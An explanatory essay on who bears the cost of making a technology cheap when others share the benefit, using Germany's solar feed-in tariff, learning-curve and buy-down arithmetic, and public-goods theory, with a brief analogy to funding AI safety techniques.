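# Who pays to make a technology cheap when others share the benefit: solar subsidies and AI safety

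## Germany's solar subsidies and the claim that others reaped the benefit

A solar panel, or photovoltaic module, turns sunlight into electricity. In 2000 that electricity cost several times as much as power from coal or gas, and hardly anyone bought panels without public support. Germany began to subsidize them, and for a few years in the mid-2000s it bought about half of all panels sold worldwide. Solar power has since become cheap. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding* that around 80% of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less over its lifetime than coal or gas. Most of the world's panels are outside Germany, and Chinese factories make most of the new ones.

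Some people conclude that Germans paid for the solar subsidies and everyone else got the benefit. That may well be true, but it depends on what the benefit was, and people who argue about the subsidies often mean different things by it. The case matters beyond solar power because many technologies get cheaper as people make and use them. Somebody has to buy the expensive early versions, and that buyer may have little claim on what later buyers save.

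### The feed-in tariff and who paid for it

Germany tried cheaper kinds of support first. According to *Three Decades of Renewable Electricity Policies in Germany* (Lauber and Mez, 2004), German renewable energy policy began in 1974, in response to the first oil crisis, and for about fifteen years the government paid for little besides research. In the early 1990s it paid most of the cost of panels on 2,250 roofs, about 5 megawatts (MW) in total. A 1990 law also required utilities to buy renewable electricity and to pay 90% of the average retail price for solar and wind, or 16 to 17 pfennigs (8 to 9 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour. That was enough to start a boom in wind turbines but was far below the cost of solar power.

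Germany's act on priority for renewable energies (*Gesetz für den Vorrang Erneuerbarer Energien*, or EEG) took effect on 1 April 2000. It set feed-in tariffs, which are guaranteed, above-market prices for electricity from chosen sources. Grid operators had to connect solar systems, take all their electricity ahead of other power, and pay at least 50.62 cents per kilowatt-hour for it. The tariff for wind was at most 9.10 cents.

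The owner of a new system kept the starting rate for 20 years. An owner whose roof produced 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year could therefore count on about €1,500 a year, whatever happened to the market. But the starting rate for new systems fell by 5% a year from 2002, so a system that went into service in 2003 earned about 45.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Later buyers needed cheaper panels to make the same return.

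At first the law also limited how much solar capacity it would support. Once solar systems under the scheme reached 350 MW, the duty to pay for new ones would lapse at the end of the following year, and parliament would have to agree on a successor rule before then. Parliament removed the limit early. In *Peering through the fog*, Heptner (2009) reports that a new law in late 2003 raised the tariff back above 50 cents with no limit on volume, and that the German market more than tripled in 2004.

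Electricity customers paid for this, not the federal budget. The local grid operator paid the owner of the panels, then passed the electricity and the cost to the operators of the long-distance grid, who shared the burden among themselves. They passed both on to the companies that sell electricity to final customers, in proportion to each company's sales. Those companies recovered the cost through a levy on their customers, including tenants with no roof of their own. In a statement to the German parliament, PHOTON described the extra cost to customers as the difference between the tariff and the cost of conventional power, multiplied by the amount of solar power. The levy, which also covered wind and other renewable sources, rose from 0.56 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 to 6.24 cents in 2014, according to the encyclopaedia article *Feed-in tariffs in Germany*.

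German tariffs never distinguished between domestic and imported panels, as Morris points out in *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV*. A German household could put Japanese or Chinese panels on its roof and collect the same 50 cents. Many governments attach a local content rule to such schemes, requiring that the subsidised product, or parts of it, be made in the country that pays.

### Buyers, prices and factories

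Drawing on a study by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, Morris puts Germany at more than half of the world solar market from 2004 to 2007. Other counts are slightly lower for 2007. NS Energy's *Worldwide solar market grows by 62% in 2007* cites figures from the consultancy Solarbuzz that put Germany at 1,328 MW that year, or 47% of the world total. "About half" seems a fair summary of the period.

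Germany's 2007 purchase was half of the market but small by later standards. The world installed 601 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of solar capacity in 2024, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, it takes about 19 hours to install as much as Germany bought in all of 2007.

Despite all this buying, prices hardly moved from their 2003 level between 2004 and 2007. Morris explains that panel makers had relied on silicon from the computer-chip industry, and German demand outran the supply. High prices then drew billions of euros into new silicon plants and panel factories, and from 2008 the price per watt dropped dramatically. Germany paid close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for power from systems that date from before 2009, but about 10 cents for power from systems that were new when Morris wrote, in the mid-2010s.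 Module prices have roughly halved again since 2023, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*.

Solar manufacturing moved largely to China while prices fell. In 2005, producers in the rich countries of the OECD, including Germany, Japan and the United States, shipped 80% of the world's modules, according to OECD figures. In 2023 they shipped less than 10%, and Chinese producers shipped more than 90%. The shift began while Germany was still the main customer. According to Solarbuzz, Chinese companies made 20% of the world's solar cells in 2006 and 35% in 2007.

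Estimates of China's current share range from about 80% to just over 90%, depending on what is counted. Factories in China made 627 of the 726 GW of modules produced in 2024, or 86%, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) from IEA PVPS, the IEA's photovoltaic research programme. Counting by company nationality can give a higher share, because Chinese firms also own much of the capacity elsewhere. China's share is even higher earlier in the supply chain. It has 95% of the world's capacity for wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells, according to IEA figures cited in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

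### What others received

Solar panels have become cheaper since 2000 partly because of *learning-by-doing*, the cost reduction that comes from experience in production rather than from research or larger factories. A plant that has made a million panels breaks fewer wafers than it did at the start, and its engineers know which steps they can skip. Research may lower costs without anyone having made a panel, for example if a laboratory finds a way to replace silicon with a thin film of a cheaper material.

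The usual way to measure the combined effect is the *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means everything made so far, and not just this year's output. If the first $Q_0$ units bring the cost to $C_0$, then after $Q$ units the cost is

$$C(Q) = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}.$$

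Roland Kupers, a former Royal Dutch Shell executive, put the learning rate for solar panels at 10 to 20% in *The birth of a power source*, a 2011 column in Eco-Business. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a panel that used to cost €100 would cost €35 at a learning rate of 10% and €11 at a rate of 20%.

The formula may also explain why one country could matter so much. Doubling total production takes only one more gigawatt when the world has made 1 GW of panels, but another 1,000 GW when it has made 1,000. Germany's purchases were largest, relative to everyone else's, when doublings were small. But the formula does not show that experience caused the savings. Research, bigger factories and cheaper silicon all arrived during the same years, and a learning rate fitted to the data does not separate their effects from those of experience.

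Panel prices can also fall without production costs falling. In 2024 several Chinese companies sold modules for less than they needed to break even, and the OECD attributes the long price decline partly to subsidised overcapacity, as well as to innovation and scale. A buyer who gets a panel below cost benefits at the expense of the factory's owners and backers, even if nobody has learned to make panels more cheaply.

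Economists call a benefit or cost a *spillover* when it reaches parties who did not pay for the activity that caused it. If manufacturers learned to make cheaper panels by filling German orders, the money a shopkeeper in Pakistan now saves on one is a spillover from subsidies that Germans funded through their electricity bills. Spillovers can also be harmful, as when German demand during the silicon shortage raised panel prices for buyers in other countries. Morris quotes a 2006 complaint in The Economist that Germany was "sucking in" panels that sunnier countries could have put to better use.

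That complaint makes sense because a panel is an ordinary private good. If it sits on a roof in Bavaria it can't sit on one in Karachi, and its owner can keep other people from using it. The knowledge of how to make the panel cheaply is different. A second factory can use the same method without leaving less of it for the first, and once the method is known it is hard to keep others away from it. Something with both properties is a *public good*. So the thing that Germans may have given the world was never the panels, which Germans kept and which still earn their owners money. It was whatever manufacturers learned by making them. (Even this is only roughly a public good, since companies can guard trade secrets, at least for a while.)

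Public goods invite *free-riding*, benefiting from what others pay for while contributing little or nothing. A government in 2004 could have let the German tariff bring prices down, bought no panels until they were cheap, and ended up with nearly the same low price without sharing the expense. If every government had done this, the early panels would have gone unsold and the low price might have arrived much later. Kupers pointed out that such a subsidy is hard to sell to voters at home because the benefits go to the whole world.

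### Two readings of the same subsidy

Kupers thought Germany deserved thanks. He wrote that the world would owe its affordable solar power to Germans, who, as the technology's big customers, were paying for "the critical cost-reduction phase". He described the policy as partly sound industrial strategy and partly Germany's share of the European effort to cut carbon emissions, but said it also meant "picking up the bill for everybody else". Hal Harvey, an American energy expert whom Morris quotes, said the Germans were not really buying power but "buying a price decline."

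Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and long-standing critic of green subsidies, argued in a Project Syndicate column that the same spending had failed and that "Europeans subsidize Chinese jobs, with no CO2 reductions." He put the bill at more than $130 billion. Solar supplied about 0.3% of Germany's total energy, and he estimated that the panels cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by about eight million tonnes, or about 1%. But he argued that this did not lower the European Union's total emissions. The EU caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade permits under the cap, so a German utility that burns less coal frees up permits for companies in Portugal or Greece. He also said that many of the promised green jobs were going to China.

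These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they don't distinguish between who made the panels, who bought them cheaply later, and who gained from lower emissions.

Lomborg's remark about jobs concerns panel manufacturing, which China did come to dominate. But in the years when Germany was half the market, Chinese companies made between a fifth and a third of the world's cells, so his description fits the years around 2012 better. It also leaves out the people who install the panels. In many rich countries, modules now account for only 10 to 15% of what a household pays for a rooftop system, according to the IEA, and much of the rest goes to work that nobody can do from abroad. The modules' share must have been larger when they were expensive. Chinese manufacturers' large market share also doesn't guarantee them large profits. Grist's *China's solar industry is losing money.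 The country is doubling down anyway* reports that they announced losses of $1.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone.

Kupers was talking mainly about the later buyers. China is also the largest of these, with about 60% of the capacity added worldwide in 2025. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) puts China's total capacity at 1,463 GW, against 180 GW in India, 117 GW in Germany, 66 GW in Brazil and 52 GW in Pakistan. Germany has kept buying at the low prices, so it got some of the savings back, though it now has about a twelfth as much solar capacity as China.

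Lower emissions help people whether or not they make or buy solar panels. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Pakistan avoids benefits Hamburg as much as Lahore. Masson and colleagues estimate that the panels in place at the start of 2025 avoid just over a billion tonnes a year, or 2.8% of the world's energy-related emissions. That is more than a hundred times the saving Lomborg counted for the panels on German roofs. His argument about the European cap doesn't apply to most of it, because most of the panels are outside Europe. Germany doesn't deserve credit for the whole billion tonnes, since other countries also paid for panels and prices might eventually have fallen without the German tariff.

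Kupers and Lomborg do disagree on that last point. Kupers held that panels got cheaper only because companies made more of them, which required someone to buy them while they were still expensive. Lomborg wanted governments to fund research first and expand production once the technology was competitive. If Lomborg is right about the order, Germans bought their panels too early, and later buyers owe them much less than Kupers thought.

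A similar question arises for AI safety techniques, the methods developers use to test, train and monitor AI systems so that they do less harm. If a company or government spends heavily to make a technique cheap, its competitors may adopt it for almost nothing, while people all over the world share in the reduced risk. Would anyone pay on those terms, and how much of the benefit would they keep?

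## When one buyer will pay to lower a cost that everyone shares

A buyer who pays extra for early solar panels, hoping to make later ones cheap, has to compare the extra cost with its own share of the benefit from lower prices. Most of the decision is simple arithmetic, and an invented example can show why one country might pay while another, facing the same prices, would not.

### The cost of reaching break-even

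The calculation starts from the learning-rate formula given earlier, also known as the experience curve. The cost of one unit is now a small $c$, because capital $C$ will stand for the whole cost of bringing the price down:

$$c(Q) = c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

A larger $b$ means a steeper fall. The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) gives $b = 0.29$ for solar modules sold between 1976 and 1992, which is a learning rate of 18%. On that curve the price falls from $32 per watt at the first megawatt to $5.90 at 340 MW. The same book cites a survey of 108 cases in manufacturing firms, where the average learning rate was also 18%. The cases ranged from costs falling by nearly half with each doubling to costs rising.

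Suppose panels cost $4 per watt when the world has made 10 GW, and the learning rate is 20%, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 0.8. Solar power can compete without support once panels reach the break-even price of $1 per watt. That takes about 6.2 doublings, which bring cumulative production to about 740 GW.

Somebody has to buy those panels, but not all of the money goes on lowering the price. A buyer who pays $4 for a watt of capacity that is worth $1 has spent $3 on the price decline and $1 on a panel. The *buy-down cost* counts only the $3. It is the total spent above the break-even price until the technology can compete without support, or the area between the experience curve and a flat line at the break-even price $p$:

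$$C = \int_{Q_0}^{Q^*}\left[c(Q) - p\right]dQ = \frac{c_0 Q_0}{1-b}\left[\left(\frac{Q^*}{Q_0}\right)^{1-b} - 1\right] - p\,(Q^* - Q_0),$$

where $Q^*$ is the production at which the cost reaches $p$. In the example, buyers spend about $1,035 billion on 732 GW of panels that are worth $732 billion to them. The buy-down cost is the difference, about $300 billion.

The International Energy Agency did this calculation for real panels and called the result "learning investments". Buyers had made $3 billion to $4 billion of these investments by 1998. With a learning rate of 20% and a break-even price of 50 cents per watt, the agency expected that another $60 billion would be needed. Anyone who offers to pay for a price decline faces a very uncertain cost, because small changes in the learning rate change the total so much. The price data also fitted learning rates of 18% and 22%, which gave $120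 billion and $40 billion. The invented example is just as sensitive, with a buy-down cost of about $460 billion at 18% and about $215 billion at 22%.

### Who would pay it alone

Let $B$ be the whole world's benefit from the low price, and suppose it is $1,500 billion. Later buyers would save roughly that much if they would otherwise have paid $1 a watt and production continued to 5,300 GW, by which time panels would cost 53 cents a watt.

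The *captured share*, $s$, is the fraction of the total benefit that goes to the party that paid. A party that cares only about its own gain will pay the whole buy-down cost alone only if

$$sB > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1}{s}.$$

In the example $B/C$ is about 5, so a country gains by paying only if it captures more than about 20% of the benefit. A country that captures 5% would spend $300 billion to gain $75 billion, so it won't pay. It would need the total benefit to be at least 20 times the cost. A country that captures 25% needs only a ratio above 4. It would gain $375 billion, about $75 billion more than it spent, even though three quarters of the benefit went to others.

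The world should pay whenever $B > C$, which is a far weaker condition. If $B/C = 3$, for example, the country with the 25% share would lose money on a purchase that is well worth making for the world.

The payer's decision doesn't depend on how many others benefit. The country with a 25% share gains $375 billion whether the rest of the world gains $1,125 billion or ten times as much. In the second case its share would be much smaller, but the total benefit $B$ would be proportionally larger, so its decision would be the same. A payer may resent the free riders, but if the benefit is knowledge, their using it doesn't reduce what the payer gets.

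The American economist Mancur Olson worked out this rule in the 1960s for groups of all kinds. He pointed out that a large group of equals may do nothing about a common interest, because each member would rather leave the cost to the others. People had often assumed that groups would act on their common interests. If four equal countries shared the $1,500 billion, each would capture 25% and have reason to pay. If 20 equal countries shared it, each would capture only 5%, which is too little to give any of them reason to pay.

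But groups of equals are unusual, and Olson's argument also covers groups with one large member. The owner of a vast estate gains far more from a cut in property taxes than the owner of a cottage, and may lobby for the cut even if no neighbour helps. The large member then bears a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

The large member will usually also supply too little. Suppose each tonne of avoided carbon dioxide is worth $100 to the world, and each additional tonne costs more to avoid than the last. A country that captures 25% of the benefit will stop once the next tonne would cost more than $25, and nobody will avoid the tonnes that would have cost between $25 and $100. A buy-down is less prone to this problem because its main benefit comes from reaching the break-even price, so a country that finds a buy-down worth paying for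 has good reason to finish it.

### What belongs in the benefit

The example assumes that the purchases cause the whole saving, which is generous. In *Solar Photovoltaics*, the energy researcher Gregory Nemet concludes that no single factor explains most of the fall in solar costs, and he counts knowledge from other industries among the causes. If half of the $1,500 billion saving would have occurred without the subsidy, the country with the 25% share gains only $188 billion, too little to justify paying for the subsidy. The International Energy Agency considered experience curves a good guide for policy but conceded that nobody had a theory to explain their shape or steepness.

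Other benefits pull the other way. A country that subsidizes solar power may also get cleaner air, a new industry, lower fuel imports or the votes of people with panels on their roofs. Call the value of these $A$. The country pays if

$$sB + A > C.$$

The country with the 5% share is $225 billion short, and it will pay if it values the side benefits at more than that. So a subsidy doesn't prove that the payer was generous or expected to capture much of the saving. But side benefits are easy to exaggerate. A job in a panel factory adds to $A$ only to the extent that the worker is better off there than in the job he would otherwise have had.

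Then there is time. The payer spends the money early and the savings come later, and most governments and firms give less weight to a dollar in the future. If $r$ is the yearly discount rate and the average dollar of savings arrives $t$ years after the average dollar of subsidy, the condition (leaving out $A$) becomes

$$\frac{sB}{(1+r)^t} > C.$$

Discounted at 3% a year over ten years, $1,500 billion of savings is worth $1,116 billion when the buyer pays. A country that receives a quarter of that gets $279 billion, which leaves it slightly behind instead of $75 billion ahead. At 5% over 20 years, the savings are worth $565 billion. The world should still go ahead, but a lone payer would need to capture more than half of the benefit to break even.

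The payer can shorten the gap somewhat by buying faster. If cumulative production grows by 15% a year, the world takes about 31 years to get from 10 GW to 740 GW. At 30% a year, it takes about 16. The International Energy Agency found a similar effect for real panels, which would break even around 2025 if growth stayed at its historical 15% and around 2015 if growth were twice as fast. But faster buying can also cause shortages, as it did with silicon in the mid-2000s.

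### Waiting for someone else to pay

Suppose now that two countries each capture 25% of the benefit. Either would come out $75 billion ahead by paying alone, but would gain the full $375 billion if the other paid instead. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each country therefore wants the technology made cheap but would much rather the other paid for it.

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, treated this kind of problem as a waiting game. In their model everyone values the public good equally, but each person's cost of supplying it is a secret. People with higher costs wait longer, so the right person, the one with the lowest cost, eventually supplies the good, but everyone goes without it until then.

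Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, asked what happens when all the costs and benefits are common knowledge. If the game can go on for ever, anybody might end up paying. If each party looks only a limited time ahead, one particular party pays immediately. The reason is that each party has a last date at which paying is still worthwhile:

$$t_i = T_i - \frac{1}{r_i}\ln\frac{R_i}{R_i - 1}.$$

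Here $T_i$ is how far ahead the party looks, and $r_i$ is its discount rate. $R_i$ is its benefit-cost ratio, calculated as if the yearly benefit lasted forever.

Suppose cheap panels would save country A $30 billion a year and country B $25 billion. Both count savings through year 30 and discount them at 5%, and whichever country pays must spend $300 billion at once. Paying stops being worthwhile for B after about year 12 and for A after about year 16, because too few years remain to recover the money. If nobody has paid by year 12, A knows that B never will, so A pays rather than go without. Shortly before year 12, B would therefore rather wait for A to pay. A can foresee this, so it gains nothing by waiting until year 12. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so A pays on the first day.

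Bilodeau and Slivinski conclude that, other things being equal, the payer will be the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio, the longest horizon or the greatest impatience. The claim about impatience applies to two parties with the same benefit-cost ratio. If they instead have the same yearly saving and up-front cost, the more impatient one has a lower ratio and, by the formula above, drops out sooner.

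Real governments don't know each other's costs and benefits, and they may well understate how much they care. The model with secret costs therefore seems closer to the truth, so a group with several willing payers may get cheap technology later than a group with one. In the example, each year of delay costs the two countries a combined $55 billion.

### Paying part of the bill

So far one party has paid for everything. But a buyer can also pay for the first few doublings and stop, and what it leaves behind is a smaller bill for the next buyer. For the invented panel, the remaining buy-down cost falls like this:

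| Made so far | Cost per watt | Buy-down cost still to pay | Smallest share that would pay the rest alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | $4.00 | $303 billion | 20% |
| 80 GW | $2.05 | $190 billion | 13% |
| 160 GW | $1.64 | $125 billion | 8% |
| 320 GW | $1.31 | $54 billion | 4% |

The country with the 5% share would not have paid at the start. Once the world has made 320 GW, the same country would gain $75 billion by spending $54 billion, and it would pay the remaining cost alone if nobody else did. The money earlier buyers spent does not affect its decision, because nobody can get that money back. Those buyers may have been enthusiasts, satellite companies with no other source of power, or a government that wanted something else from the subsidy.

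So even if nobody in a group would pay the full cost of making a technology cheap, the group may still cover it if someone has a reason to pay for the beginning. A government that understands this may try to stop paying early and leave the rest to others, but it risks stalling progress because the others may wait for it to finish.

Contributions can also replace each other. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses how far public spending on a good "crowds out" private giving when everyone decides independently how much to give. Crowding out means that people give less because someone else has given more. For example, a country that had planned to subsidize 20 GW of panels may trim its programme when a neighbour announces 10 GW. The world's total then rises by less than 10 GW, because the neighbour's spending has partly replaced the first country's.

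They also found that a small shift of wealth among people who all contribute leaves total contributions unchanged, because those who become richer give more and those who become poorer give less by the same amount. This result matters below because it determines whether a country gains from its own inventions.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

The effect of the buy-down depends on total purchases. A gigawatt that Germany buys lowers the cost as much as one that Japan buys, provided manufacturers can pool what they learn. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods like this, which depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, from two other kinds.

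With a *weakest-link* good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest effort provides. If each farmer along a river builds the stretch of dyke on his own land, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. A farmer whose neighbours have all built to two metres has a strong reason to do the same, because a lower stretch would flood his land as well as theirs, but he has no reason to build higher.

With a *best-shot* good, everyone's benefit depends only on the largest effort. If several laboratories look for a better solar cell, the world will use the best one and the other designs will be worth little. A person who expects someone else to do well therefore has little reason to contribute.

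Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods that depend on the sum of contributions. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory for all three kinds of goods.

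Scott Barrett, an economist who works on international agreements, later applied the same distinctions to goods that countries share. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but a disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. A best-shot good such as asteroid deflection can still be supplied, because a country will act alone if its own gain exceeds the whole cost, and the others don't need to duplicate the work.

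A technology can involve best-shot, summation and weakest-link problems at different stages. Finding a new kind of solar cell is close to a best-shot problem. Lowering the cost of a known cell depends on total purchases, and the climate benefit depends on total emission cuts. A safety standard may be a weakest-link problem if a failure at one careless firm hurts everyone.

### When a cheaper technology hurts its inventor

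The German economists Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad showed in 1994 that a country can lose by finding a cheaper way to cut its own emissions, even if the discovery costs nothing. *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology* (Konrad 1992), an early version of the argument, goes further. It shows that a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions more expensive, even when a better one is available for the same price.

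The reason is that countries decide how much to cut their emissions partly by what they expect others to do. When one country has high costs, the others expect it to cut little, and because they also suffer from climate change, they cut more themselves. They cut less when its costs are low, because they expect it to cut a lot. Konrad adds that high costs may help even when countries expect to negotiate a treaty. The others know that if the talks fail, the country with the expensive technology will do little and they will have to make up for it, which strengthens that country's bargaining position.

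*Technological Transfers in Global Climate Policy* (Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer, 2015) models ten identical countries. Each divides its income, here 100 units, between its own consumption and emission cuts, and one unit of income buys one unit of cuts. Each country's welfare is its consumption multiplied by the total cuts of all ten, and each decides for itself how much to spend on cuts. In equilibrium, every country spends 9.1 units on cuts, and the total is 90.9.

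In the next case, one country discovers, at no cost, a technology that gives 10% more cuts for the same money. The table shows what happens if it keeps the technology to itself and if other countries get it too. Welfare before the discovery is 100.

| Other countries that get the technology | Inventor's spending on cuts | Total cuts | Inventor's welfare | Welfare of countries with the old technology |
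|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 91.8 | 93 | 102 |
| Three | 14.0 | 94.5 | 98 | 108 |
| Five | 12.4 | 96.4 | 102 | 112 |
| All nine | 9.1 | 100.0 | 110 | – |

If the inventor keeps the technology to itself, it nearly doubles its spending on cuts because each unit of spending now buys a larger cut. The other nine countries respond by reducing theirs from 9.1 to 8.2. Total cuts rise by only 1%, and the inventor gives up so much consumption to get them that it ends up worse off than it would have been without the discovery.

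When other countries get the technology too, they have the same reason to do more, so the inventor no longer makes the extra effort alone. For small improvements, Buchholz and colleagues calculate that a single inventor gains if at least five of the other nine countries get the full benefit. If all nine get the technology, each needs only a little under half of the improvement. They suggest that giving away patents on green technology may be in the inventor's own interest.

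Under the rule $sB > C$, the payer gains nothing from the benefit that goes to others. But in the Buchholz–Konrad setting, the payer wants others to have the technology because they will use it to supply something that the payer also enjoys. *Technology Diffusion, Abatement Cost, and Transboundary Pollution* (Tarui and Heal, 2008) likewise finds that countries don't always invest too little in clean technology when each decides for itself. In some cases they invest more than would be best for the world, depending on how far the technology spreads and how much it lowers the cost of cutting the next tonne of pollution.

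The last column of the table shows that the countries that gain most are those that stay with the old technology, since they benefit from the extra cuts while doing less themselves. In this model, a country should turn down the better technology even if it is offered for free. Buchholz and colleagues mention some ways to overcome this problem, such as technology that reduces local air pollution as well as carbon dioxide, or firms in the inventing country that sell most of the world's equipment and can set the standard for it.

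Crowding out is probably not a serious problem for solar panels. In the model, every emission cut is a sacrifice. But a household in Karachi that buys a panel because it costs less than grid power isn't sacrificing anything, and it has no reason to refuse a cheaper panel just because Germany has bought a lot of them. Crowding out matters more while panels are still expensive and every government that supports them is giving something up.

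A seller of the technology can have the same interest in spreading it as an inventor. Kessing (2025), in *Market power and global public goods*, considers a country that is the world's only supplier of goods such as solar panels. Such a country would normally do best to charge foreigners more, but Kessing finds that it should subsidize its exports if it also cares about the climate and cuts its own emissions. The subsidy transfers money to the importers, but by the earlier result about shifts of wealth, this does not hurt the supplier, because it can cut its own emissions less while the importers do more. The lower price also encourages the importers to buy more panels than they would with the transfer alone, so the supplier gains overall.

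The argument holds only if the supplier is rich enough, and cares enough about the climate, to keep cutting emissions itself. A country that makes panels only for export earnings has no such reason to sell them cheaply.

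## How German-funded cost reductions reached other countries

German subsidies could have lowered the price a household in Pakistan pays for a solar panel in two ways. The household may have bought from a factory that got better at making panels by filling German orders, or from another factory whose engineers learned those methods elsewhere. Only the second requires knowledge to leave the firm that first acquired it, and firms have good reasons to prevent that.

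### Panels, machines and engineers

Trade is the simplest channel. Panels are cheap to ship, so a manufacturer that learns to make them cheaply for one country can sell them cheaply in others. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025) note in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* that Germany was importing most of its panels by the early 2010s. The factories that gained experience from German demand were therefore largely foreign, and they already had customers in other countries.

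Chinese factories also bought production equipment from German, Swiss and American firms. If a new machine slices wafers more thinly, the factory that buys it doesn't have to work out the method itself. German orders for panels led to orders for machines, which gave equipment makers a reason to develop better machines that they could sell to anyone. This is only partly a spillover, since the Chinese factories paid for the equipment, but competition between equipment makers probably kept the price well below what a good machine saved its owner.

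People also carried knowledge between countries. Some of the engineers who built up China's solar industry had trained abroad, and someone who has run a production line in one country can set up a similar one in another.

Firms can also learn by watching each other. In *Demanding Innovation* (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2023), Gerarden reports that the large panel makers ran their own research laboratories and did not directly share intellectual property. But they mostly used established methods whose patents had expired, and the hard part was making those methods work in a factory. When one firm succeeds, its rivals can see that it is possible. Gerarden thinks this may help explain why so many manufacturers moved to PERC, a cell design with an extra layer at the back that makes better use of the light.

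Suppliers can spread a method without any contact between rivals. A company that develops a better silver paste for one panel maker will usually want to sell it to the others.

### How much learning leaves the firm

Economists can't observe know-how directly, so they infer how it spreads from costs and output. The classic attempt looked at computer memory chips. Like solar cells, these chips start as slices of silicon, and manufacturers learn a great deal by making them. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be faulty, but with experience the share can fall below 10%.

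Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of memory chips. They assumed that a firm's costs depend on its total experience,

$$E = Q_{\text{own}} + \alpha\, Q_{\text{home}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{abroad}},$$

where $Q_{\text{own}}$ is everything the firm has made so far, $Q_{\text{home}}$ is what other firms in its country have made, and $Q_{\text{abroad}}$ is what foreign firms have made. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, all learning stays inside the firm. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is zero, it spreads freely within the country and stops at the border.

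The data fitted neither of these. On average, $\alpha$ was 0.28 and $\gamma$ was 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm. Whether the other firm was at home or abroad made no clear difference. The learning rate averaged 20%.

A spillover of about 30% can have a large effect because there are many other firms. Suppose a company has made 10 million chips, other companies in its country have also made 10 million, and foreign companies 30 million. Its experience is then worth 10 + 2.8 + 9.6, or 22.4 million chips, more than half of it from other firms. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that subsidizes its own chip makers "in part provides an international public good."

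Germany's tariff also paid for foreign panels. A Chinese manufacturer that filled a German order got the full benefit of its own experience, not just the third or so that might have spilled over from a German competitor. If solar learning works at all like chip learning, a local content rule would have slowed the spread of know-how considerably but not stopped it.

Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge moved between firms. If firms traded it through joint ventures or hired each other's engineers, then they paid for some of what looks like a spillover. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two cases out of seven. Since a generation lasted three to five years, they thought the gains from subsidizing chip makers might not last long. Solar experience probably kept its value longer, because basic panel technology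 changed little in the decade before Gerarden's study.

Newer evidence from chip making also suggests that learning crosses borders. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate a learning rate of about 22% for 2004 to 2019 and find strong spillovers between countries. When they leave out those spillovers, firms appear to learn much less. Outside the United States, they find no country that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Their data can't show how knowledge spreads either, but they suspect it spreads through licences, foreign investment, research partnerships, recruited engineers, and shared customers and suppliers.

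Most of these channels require someone's consent. A firm can refuse to license a method, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that companies may cut certain countries off from the most advanced technology.

There is less direct evidence for solar panels. Gerarden and colleagues cite a study by Myojo and Ohashi of Japanese panel makers from 1997 to 2007, which found only small effects from learning-by-doing and small spillovers between firms. Gerarden and colleagues add that the study does not fully account for how firms plan ahead. Still, it is a reason not to assume the chip results apply unchanged to solar panels.

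### How competition lowers the price

A factory that lowers its costs can keep its price the same, so whether buyers gain depends largely on its competitors. Gerarden uses a standard model in which firms sell identical panels and each decides how many to sell. Each extra panel a firm sells slightly lowers the price of all panels, including the firm's others. A firm with a small market share has few other panels, so it loses little from the lower price and keeps expanding until the price is close to its cost.

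If $P$ is the price, $m_i$ is firm $i$'s share of the market, and buyers purchase $\varepsilon$ percent more when the price falls by 1%, the firm's cost of making one more watt must be

$$c_i = P\left(1 - \frac{m_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Adding this up over all $N$ firms, whose shares sum to 1, gives the price in terms of the average cost $\bar c$:

$$P = \frac{\bar c}{1 - \dfrac{1}{N\varepsilon}}.$$

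Gerarden's estimates of $\varepsilon$ range from about 1.3 in Japan to 2.5 in Germany. With 15 firms, these estimates put the price only 3 to 6% above the average cost. With three firms and an $\varepsilon$ of 1.36, his estimate for the world outside Germany, Japan and the United States, the price would be 32% above the average cost.

The formula also shows why imitation matters so much to buyers. Suppose one of 15 firms finds a way to save 10 cents per watt. The average cost falls by two thirds of a cent and the price by about the same, so the firm keeps nearly all of the saving on each panel. In this model, once the other 14 firms have copied it, the price has fallen by slightly more than 10 cents and the inventor has lost its gain.

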